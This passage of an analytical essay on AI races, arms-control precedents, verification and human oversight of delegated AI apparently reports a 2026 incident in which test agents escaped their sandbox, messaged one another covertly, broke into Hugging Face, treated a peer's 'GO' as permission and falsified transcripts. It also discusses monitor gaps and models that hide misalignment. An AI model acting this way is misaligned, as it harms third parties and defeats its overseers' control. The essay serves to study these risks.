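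Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have promoted the story of an AI race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. These companies have an interest in avoiding regulation, which is a reason to check their claims about China, though the claims may still be true.

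China's public conduct is better evidence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about getting people to use AI widely than about building the most advanced models. The American government has not always acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under conditions.

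Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. The month before, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had called superintelligence his company's ultimate goal. Alibaba's goal is not a national strategy, but American companies also began pursuing AGI before their government showed much interest, and a government can quickly adopt a company's project.

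The sources for doubting that China is racing are less independent than they look. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the Transformer article is based on a paper he co-wrote. The sources also rely on China's public actions, and a government that wanted to win by surprise would not announce its plans. Katzke and Futerman point out that a very large project would be hard to hide, which is some reassurance, but this would matter less if superintelligence needed fewer chips than people expect.

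Overall, the evidence suggests that China's government has not been racing to superintelligence. Americans therefore have no good reason to treat a Chinese race as certain, but they cannot rule one out in the future, perhaps in response to an American race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even a country with a good selfish reason to race would have a moral reason only if its victory were also much better for the rest of the world.

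A country can also hand over control to AI without racing to superintelligence. If China concentrates on using AI throughout its economy, it might come to depend on fairly ordinary systems before anyone builds a superintelligent one. Companies elsewhere would then face pressure to automate their own decisions, but an American general would not have the same reason to fear sudden defeat.

### Two Cold War agreements

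Rivals have agreed to limit dangerous technology before. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They were in an arms race and had nearly gone to war over Cuba a year earlier. None of the three is known to have carried out another atmospheric test. Each could monitor the others from outside their borders, because such explosions spread radioactive material that aircraft and ground stations could detect.

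The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, because the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections with the United States and Britain. All three countries went on testing underground, so the treaty did not end the arms race. France and China did not sign it and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The first three countries still kept to their agreement. Their restraint was worthwhile even though others did not join them, because it greatly reduced radioactive fallout and the French and Chinese tests did not threaten to decide a war.

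Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, as another case in which shared danger led enemies to restrain themselves. The precedent is much less encouraging than they suggest. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

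The convention had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. An AI agreement would face a similar problem, because a data centre can run a harmless model one week and train a dangerous one the next. Understanding the danger may not make governments keep to an agreement either. Soviet officials went ahead with their programme even though they knew that diseases could spread back to their own people.

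The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969 and was not defeated as a result. It could survive being cheated because its nuclear weapons could still deter an attack. If superintelligence gave a cheater a decisive advantage, cheating could be disastrous for those who complied, so an AI agreement without inspections would be much more dangerous to keep. The biological weapons case would be a closer comparison if AI gave only a temporary lead.

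### Restraint and competition in 2026

AI companies showed in 2026 that they could stop some of their work without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

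OpenAI went further in September. After an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A model without tools can give advice but can't run code or send commands. OpenAI was therefore taking back authority it had already given to AI systems, as well as slowing its research.

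These pauses count against the strongest form of the competition premise, that competition prevents a company from holding back at all. They are weaker evidence that a company could hold back for longer. Both companies acted after their own systems had caused trouble, and carrying on might have exposed them to lawsuits and angry customers. A company might pause for a few weeks for these reasons but still refuse to pause for a year.

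On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said Amodei was right, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

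OpenAI therefore matched the part of Amodei's proposal that requires the least sacrifice. An evaluator inside a company may find problems that cause delays, but the company has not promised to slow down. Agreeing that everyone should slow down is also easier than slowing down. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's pause (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Google may have planned the announcement long before, so the timing does not show that it was trying to take advantage of the pause.

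President Donald Trump refused to slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and report that his administration uses the fear of losing ground to oppose regulation. But on 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord places similar expectations on several competitors, which is the right approach to a race between companies, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

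Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If one government's AI system accidentally attacked something in the other's country, officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before anyone retaliated. The channel does not limit what either country builds or automates. But the talks are evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI to some extent, and they could lead to agreements that inspectors can check.

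### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of an AI programme to monitor. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so inspectors could record new ones as they leave the factory and later check that each is where its owner says. They would have more trouble with the millions of chips that companies already own, and with smugglers. A country might also learn to make good enough chips in factories that no inspector visits.

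Very large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 advanced chips uses more than 100 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a small city, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. A government could put the same chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power, or spread them across many smaller buildings, though the distance between the chips would slow training.

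Training runs are harder to check because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. A data centre answering customers' questions can look much like one training a new model from the outside. Inspectors would need the operator's records or trusted monitoring equipment on site, and the operator would worry about inspectors stealing its secrets. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept this much monitoring.

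Even complete records of chips and training runs would miss a lot. A team could use a few hundred chips to make an important discovery about algorithms. Spies could steal a finished model, and engineers could make an existing one much more capable by giving it better tools. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

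Imperfect inspections can still deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that cheats unnoticed gets 7 instead of 6. If its rival notices early and speeds up too, it gets only 5, so cheating is worthwhile on average only if the chance of early detection is below 50%. Late detection is much less useful. If a country needs six months of cheating to gain a decisive lead and inspectors take eight months to confirm the violation, they will be too late. Inspectors also have to avoid false alarms, because a country that wrongly believed its rival was cheating might start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

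The results of *Racing to the Precipice* are another reason to be careful about what inspectors disclose. If they told each side exactly how far the other had got, they could encourage whichever was behind to take risks. They would do better to report only whether each country was keeping to the limits. However, some of what they learned would probably leak, and secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

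It is even harder to verify whether a government has handed control to an AI system than whether it has built a powerful one. An inspector can count the chips in a military data centre without learning whether an officer reads the system's recommendations before approving them. A limit on computing power can restrict how capable a system is, but it cannot stop a government from giving a weaker system too much authority. To prevent that, inspectors would have to watch decisions being made, which few armies would allow.

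### Telling a forced choice from a free one

A race is poor evidence that countries have no choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, but countries will also race in a stag hunt, where both prefer mutual restraint, if each expects the other to race. To find out which situation they are in, one side has to offer restraint that the other can check. Suppose the United States offered to cap its largest training runs, opened those data centres to inspectors and asked China to do the same. If China's leaders took the risk of losing control seriously, trusted the inspections and still refused, they would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma or want to dominate. If they accepted and kept to the cap for several years, that would show that restraint had been possible. If they refused because they did not trust the inspections, that would suggest the inspections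 needed improving.

Smaller tests are possible without a treaty. If rivals used OpenAI's pauses to take its customers permanently, other companies would have good reason to avoid pausing. If most customers stayed, or left only for companies with similar safeguards, the commercial pressure would be weaker than companies often claim. The risk of restraint also depends on how long a technological lead lasts. Falling behind is a temporary problem if rivals keep copying each new model within a few months, but restraint by one country becomes much more dangerous for it if a leader's AI systems start improving themselves so fast that nobody can catch up.

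Armed forces could run exercises in which one side requires human approval and the other does not. They would have to test each task separately, because human approval that is too slow for missile defence may be no disadvantage in a week-long campaign. If commanders in such a campaign did no worse when officers had to approve each strike, competition would be no reason to drop that requirement.

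## Can people keep control of what they delegate?

Requiring an officer to approve each strike is worth the delay only if the officer can tell when the AI system is wrong. Otherwise the officer can reject a strike but has no good way to decide when to do so. Supervision gets harder as people delegate more, and they already delegate a great deal in AI research.

### What AI companies have delegated

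Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, collected the companies' own figures in November 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) looks separately at who does the work, who reviews it and who makes the decisions.

| Part of AI research | What the companies report | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and experiments | Claude writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic adopts and "leads" 26% of its research work. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort per human workday | Set tasks, correct mistakes, approve results |
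| Safety review of agents' activity | AI monitors screen most of it | Read a small selection of what the monitors flag |
| Research priorities | Agents design some experiments | Set the overall direction |
| Large training runs and releases | No delegation | Make the decision |

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the task from a general request while people supervise it, correct it and approve the result. The share that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A person may still have chosen the task, so the figure does not measure how often Claude decides what to research. In one Anthropic project, though, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction.

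People read very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and staff then read about 50, which is no more than about one in a million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding sessions reached a human reviewer.

These figures cover only dedicated safety review, and engineers probably see more of the agents' work in their normal work. Reading so few transcripts would be sensible if the monitors reliably flagged the dangerous ones. But Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human reviewers, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

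People still make the biggest decisions. Apollo writes in the summary of its report that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions, but writes more cautiously in the body that consequential decisions of this kind remain under human control. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which.

All these numbers come from the companies, which choose what to measure and when to publish. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, as it noted when it published the figure in September. A company that wants to impress investors might overstate how much its AI does, while one that fears regulation might understate it. Outsiders have had limited success in checking. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence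 was missing from the published version. (Apollo itself tests companies' monitors, so it has a professional interest in more outside testing.)

By the definitions used here, Anthropic and OpenAI have already handed over control of many small research decisions, because nobody checks them case by case. They can still take it back, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed. But the time saved makes it tempting to drop the remaining human checks. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond, so without that wait they could finish in about a fifth of the time.

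### Armies, markets and governments

Armies use AI to find targets and plan attacks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps officers identify targets. Using Maven, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq War. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

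American policy still requires commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force, and in these accounts commanders make the decisions using information from Maven. But if twenty people do the work of 2,000, far fewer people can notice that a target is wrong.

A human decision can also cover many targets at once. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to require for a target. If so, the most important human decision was setting that threshold, which applied to every name on the list.

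Financial firms let software trade without human approval because people are too slow. In late July 2012 the American firm Knight Capital began installing new trading software on its eight servers, but missed one of them. On 1 August an old program on that server started sending orders by mistake, and Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had the authority to stop the program, but its staff could not work out how to do so in time. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which increased the losses.

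Australia's government delegated a simpler task in its "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. A computer took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so the system would treat the benefits as an overpayment. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches, but under the scheme recipients had to prove the computer wrong. Although the government could have switched the system off at any time, it took four years to do so and unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

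Neither case involved advanced AI. In both, people had the authority to intervene but either did not understand what was going wrong or did not want to act on it.

### How well people check AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that this bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because an automated aid misidentified aircraft and the Army normally relied on the automatic settings.

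Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice when identifying aircraft. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was sometimes wrong. Participants were told that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

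People with the least experience with AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the comparison group switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so these figures understate how often people followed wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the comparison group followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill.

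The cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser was reliable. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for armies that train their officers well. But the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did, so the comparison cannot show that their training made the difference. The public also had good reason to take advice, since they did barely better than chance in the practice rounds, at 52%.

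The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Since the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, this would mean people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. The 45% figure probably includes participants who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is poor evidence that people distrust AI.

An aircraft identification is also much easier to check than most of what AI systems now do. A cadet can compare a wing with a picture in a few seconds, whereas an engineer may need days to check a large change to a program. Pistillo and colleagues mention a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. The figure would be more informative if we knew how many would have chosen that option anyway, but it suggests that an agent that prepares the options can strongly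 influence the person choosing between them.

Better AI may make people worse supervisors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system make a mistake every week knows to keep checking it, but after two years without a mistake, checking will seem like a waste of time.

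### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If supervisors tend to accept an AI system's recommendations, its recommendations in a crisis matter a great deal. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

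In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the change was accidental.

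No model chose to make concessions or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats produced counter-escalation more often than compliance. Full-scale strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

The models also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Claude won all its games without a deadline and a third of those with one. A defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises might have judged it too passive, and would not have known how it behaved under a deadline.

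Rivera and others (2024) had earlier found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. Payne also cites Lamparth and others (2024), who found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The comparison with experts is important because people escalate in war games too, and Payne's tournament had no human players.

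Simulations like these cannot show what would happen in a real command centre. A real leader has advisers, allies and a public to answer to, and can telephone the enemy or wait. In Payne's tournament, a model had to choose an action every turn, and every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged aggressive play. No lives were at stake, and a model trained on thousands of war stories may treat the scenario as another one. An army would also give a model different instructions and would probably have officers review its advice. The tournament had only 21 games, so a few different results could have changed the win rates considerably.

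The results therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a war would be if AI systems advised governments, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model will be cautious about nuclear weapons just because most people are.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the experiments and simulations, AI systems stayed within the role people had given them. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their role and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

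OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. The set included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. The company had turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

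The agents got around both restrictions. They left messages for one another in a shared software service, reached the internet and looked for help with the exercises. Between 11 and 13 July they ran programs on Hugging Face's servers, obtained login credentials and copied some private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

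Agents had worked out early how to produce the answers without doing the exercises. But they had read that the test would also check how they got their answers, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and some refused to take part. One stopped because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI had not authorised either agent. A company that relies on agents to ask permission also has to make sure they know who can give it.

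OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. One team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required". In early July the agents overloaded the shared service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it, removed the agents' access and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents found another way to communicate.

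The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI had AI monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT made this kind of attack more than 100 times less likely. Both findings come from tests the company itself ran after the event, when it knew what to look for. If they are right, the incident mainly shows the danger of testing capable models without the protections that customers get, and is little evidence of how ChatGPT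 behaves for ordinary users.

METR's account is more independent but also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts using AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to supervise AI systems by reading their records afterwards.

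Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI comes from people over-relying on it rather than from autonomy itself. The Hugging Face incident partly fits this argument, because OpenAI's staff trusted the test environment to contain the agents. But more scepticism about the agents' advice would not have helped, because they weren't giving any. OpenAI had given them no authority over Hugging Face, and the attack depended on their capabilities.

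OpenAI reacted much faster in September, when another agent got around its internet restrictions. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run still took two and a half hours, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They also calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 alerts and staff could review only 50 a week, as at Anthropic, clearing the backlog would take years. A company would surely assign more reviewers in an emergency, but perhaps not the hundred times as many needed to finish in a week.

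### What a person can catch and what a halt can catch

The best-known case of a person stopping an automated system's mistake is from 1983, when Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet missile warning to be a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles instead of hundreds, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

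Petrov knew what a real attack would probably look like, and the warning system did not take this into account. A human check is most useful when the person has information like this that does not come from the machine. If an AI system had combined the satellite and radar data into one recommendation, its operator might have had nothing to compare that recommendation with.

His decision was also partly luck. He later said that he had not been sure the warning was false, and that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed it on. That would not necessarily have led to war, since his superiors could have doubted it too. A safeguard that depends on who is on duty is better than none, but nobody should give a machine more authority on the assumption that the next officer will act as Petrov did.

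Petrov had minutes to think, but on 6 May 2010 American share prices fell too fast for anyone to deliberate. A fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate tied to the volume of trading, regardless of the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume and made the first program sell faster. The Dow Jones index lost about 9% of its value before it began to recover.

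An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased and some buyers returned, and prices began to rise soon after trading resumed. The rule only had to detect that the next trades were likely to move the price too far, without identifying the fund or the reason prices were falling. But some individual shares went on trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, and the exchanges later had to cancel thousands of trades.

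An automatic halt works well when stopping is safe. A futures market can close for five seconds without hurting anyone, but a missile defence that pauses during an attack may let the missile through. A power grid cannot just stop either, so its operator needs a simpler way to keep supplying power while engineers find the fault. Not launching is the safe default for nuclear weapons, so launch systems are good candidates for a rule that stops everything until a person has reviewed the situation.

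The system must also be unable to change or disable the halt. The trading programs of 2010 could not change the exchange's rule. OpenAI's agents, however, gained administrator access to parts of the company's systems, and a stop button on a computer that an agent controls may not work when people need it.

### People make mistakes too

The comparison so far makes people look better than they are, because human judgement in security matters is often bad. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, which suggests that their employers had made little effort to correct the problem.

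People can cause deaths by overruling a machine as well as by obeying one. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

If an AI system makes fewer mistakes than the people who review it, their review may do more harm than good. Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches 92% of its mistakes, as the cadets did in the easier rounds. Review then reduces mistakes overall only if the reviewer overrules fewer than about 1.9% of the system's correct decisions. If the system's error rate falls to 0.1%, the limit falls to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100, and few people are that consistent. For routine decisions that people can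 fix later, such as approving small loans, this is a strong argument for letting a very accurate system decide and checking a sample of the results.

The argument fails when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the system proposes military strikes, still with an error rate of 0.1%, and a wrong strike is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly holding back. Review is then worthwhile even if it blocks up to about 92% of justified strikes. These numbers are invented, but most decisions that could contribute to human extinction are like this because nobody can reverse them.

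Averages can also hide mistakes that happen together. If a thousand officers each have a 1% chance of misreading a warning, about ten of them will misread it and the others can object, but a thousand copies of one AI system with the same error rate may all misread it at once. And a good average record can't rule out a misaligned system of the kind Carlsmith describes, which behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending and do something terrible.

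### Evidence that would justify wider authority

An organisation that wants to give an AI system more authority can start by testing the system's reliability. If the system fails with probability p on each test, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers therefore need about 3/p tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 decisions takes about 30,000 tests, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million.

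Companies can run tests on that scale for tasks such as sorting invoices or fixing small software faults. The results are useful only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way in both. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Until tests can do this, passing even a large number of them is weak evidence that a system is safe to trust with more power.

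Organisations should test the supervisors as well. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws in agents' work, such as a security hole hidden in code, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto the screens of airport baggage scanners. A company could also give executives flawed proposals from AI agents, such as one to release a model that has failed a safety test, and see how many they reject. People may be more careful if they suspect a test, so the true rate of missed flaws is probably somewhat higher than the measured one.

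These tests would be most informative if companies also published a list of the decisions that only people may make, and reported every time an AI agent made one anyway. Pistillo and colleagues want government assessors or other outsiders to check such reports. Outside checks seem necessary because a company racing its competitors has an incentive to judge its own supervision adequate.

Evidence that people can take back control has to come from practice. A power grid operator could switch off its AI system for a day every few months, without warning its engineers, and see whether they can keep the power on. If they manage it only with difficulty, the operator should train or hire more engineers before delegating anything else. An AI company could run a similar test by cutting off its agents' access to its computers at a random moment and timing how long they all take to stop.

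People then have to be able to stop a system before it can do irreversible harm. In July, OpenAI's agents took about three days to get from their new message board to Hugging Face's servers. A response as fast as the one in September, which took two and a half hours, would have stopped them with days to spare. That would be far too slow for a trading program like Knight Capital's, which needed an automatic halt, or for an agent that could copy itself to other companies' computers within minutes.

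People could give an AI system wider authority over some tasks one step at a time. It might begin by drafting a power grid's schedules, then set them for a single district, and later for a region, as long as engineers kept showing in drills that they could take back control. This approach would not work for the decision to use nuclear weapons, because nobody has records of thousands of real nuclear crises on which to test a system, and no drill could show that people can reverse the decision after the missiles have launched.

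## Who may accept a risk of extinction for everyone?

A government could wrong the people it puts at risk even if handing over control is its own best option. In the earlier example with one rival, the handover had the lower expected loss for the deciding side, but it raised everybody's risk of extinction from 27% to 34.3%. A farmer in Kenya would bear the added risk and gain nothing from that side's victory, and the calculation leaves out whether she agreed to it.

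### Consent and everyday risks

Surgeons need a patient's consent even for an operation that would clearly help, but applying that rule to every risk of death would stop ordinary life. Decker points out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people endanger others when they drive to work or pass on the flu, so the possibility that AI might kill somebody cannot settle the argument by itself. A rule of unanimous consent would let any one of eight billion people veto a new power station. It could also block a delay in AI development, because people with incurable diseases might object to being left to die.

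In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a less demanding test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian never agrees to the danger from each passing car, but she benefits from the same roads when she takes a bus or calls an ambulance. Drivers must pass a driving test and carry insurance, and the police stop drunk drivers.

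Some delegation to AI could meet Hansson's test. If an AI system balances a region's electricity supply, the people who might suffer a blackout also get cheaper power, and they can claim compensation or demand that engineers take over again. Handing AI systems control of weapons or AI research is much harder to defend this way, because the danger extends to everyone while the first gains go to a few governments and shareholders. Carlsmith, who accepted shares in Anthropic when he joined, acknowledged in the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that what is best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. An AI executive would die along with everyone else, so he has more reason to be careful than the owner of a factory that poisons a distant town. But he may also stand to become enormously rich, and so accept odds that most people would refuse.

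People disagree about whether he should defer to those who are more cautious. *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* discusses an example by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which the leader of a climbing party must decide whether to go on. Pettigrew concludes that she should descend if her companions are more risk-averse than she is. A leader who only wants to maximise total happiness would have no reason to defer to them, except that the danger might upset them. Most people would probably agree with Pettigrew, even though the climbers chose to be there.

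### Permanent harm to everyone

Insurance, compensation and learning from accidents all require survivors. Road deaths led governments to require seat belts, but nobody could improve the rules after an extinction. People also can't move away from the danger the way they can move away from a chemical plant.

Elected governments often take risks, such as building dams or going to war, without asking each citizen. Citizens accept their authority partly because the next government can change course. An irreversible handover to AI would remove that protection from every later electorate, so an ordinary election victory is a poor basis for it. It is an even poorer basis for endangering foreigners, who cannot vote in that election. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and the United States and China together have only about a fifth.

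Future people cannot consent to anything, including the nuclear weapons they will inherit, so their lack of consent cannot be decisive. If humanity died out, there would also be no later generation to complain, though many philosophers think the loss of those lives would still be terrible. Permanent loss of control to AI is a clearer wrong to future people, because they would exist and live under an arrangement they did not choose and could not change.

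AI companies have a weaker claim than governments to decide for others whether to accept a risk of extinction. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) asks on what basis these companies could consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology. The most powerful AI systems are so hard to understand that they could hardly meet even a requirement of publicity (roughly, that people can know how and why someone exercises power over them). Carlsmith, though he joined one of these companies, thinks no private business should be able to expose all of humanity to such a danger.

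### "If we do not, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that somebody equally qualified will take the job if he refuses. He could mean that his decision makes no difference, that it makes things less bad, or that nobody can blame him, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

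Glover warns that a contribution can look like nothing just because the whole problem is large. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. The first time, each bandit steals one bowl. The next week, each takes one bean from every bowl and claims he has harmed nobody because no villager would miss one bean. The villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that a bandit who contributes a hundredth of the harm is responsible for a hundredth of it, which is one villager's lunch.

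Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each hand control to an AI system with an independent 2% chance of causing extinction. The total risk is 9.6%. If one of them holds back and nobody takes its place, the total falls to 7.8%, which in a world of eight billion people means nearly 150 million fewer expected deaths. Even if an equally dangerous replacement were 90% likely to appear, holding back would still prevent about 15 million expected deaths.

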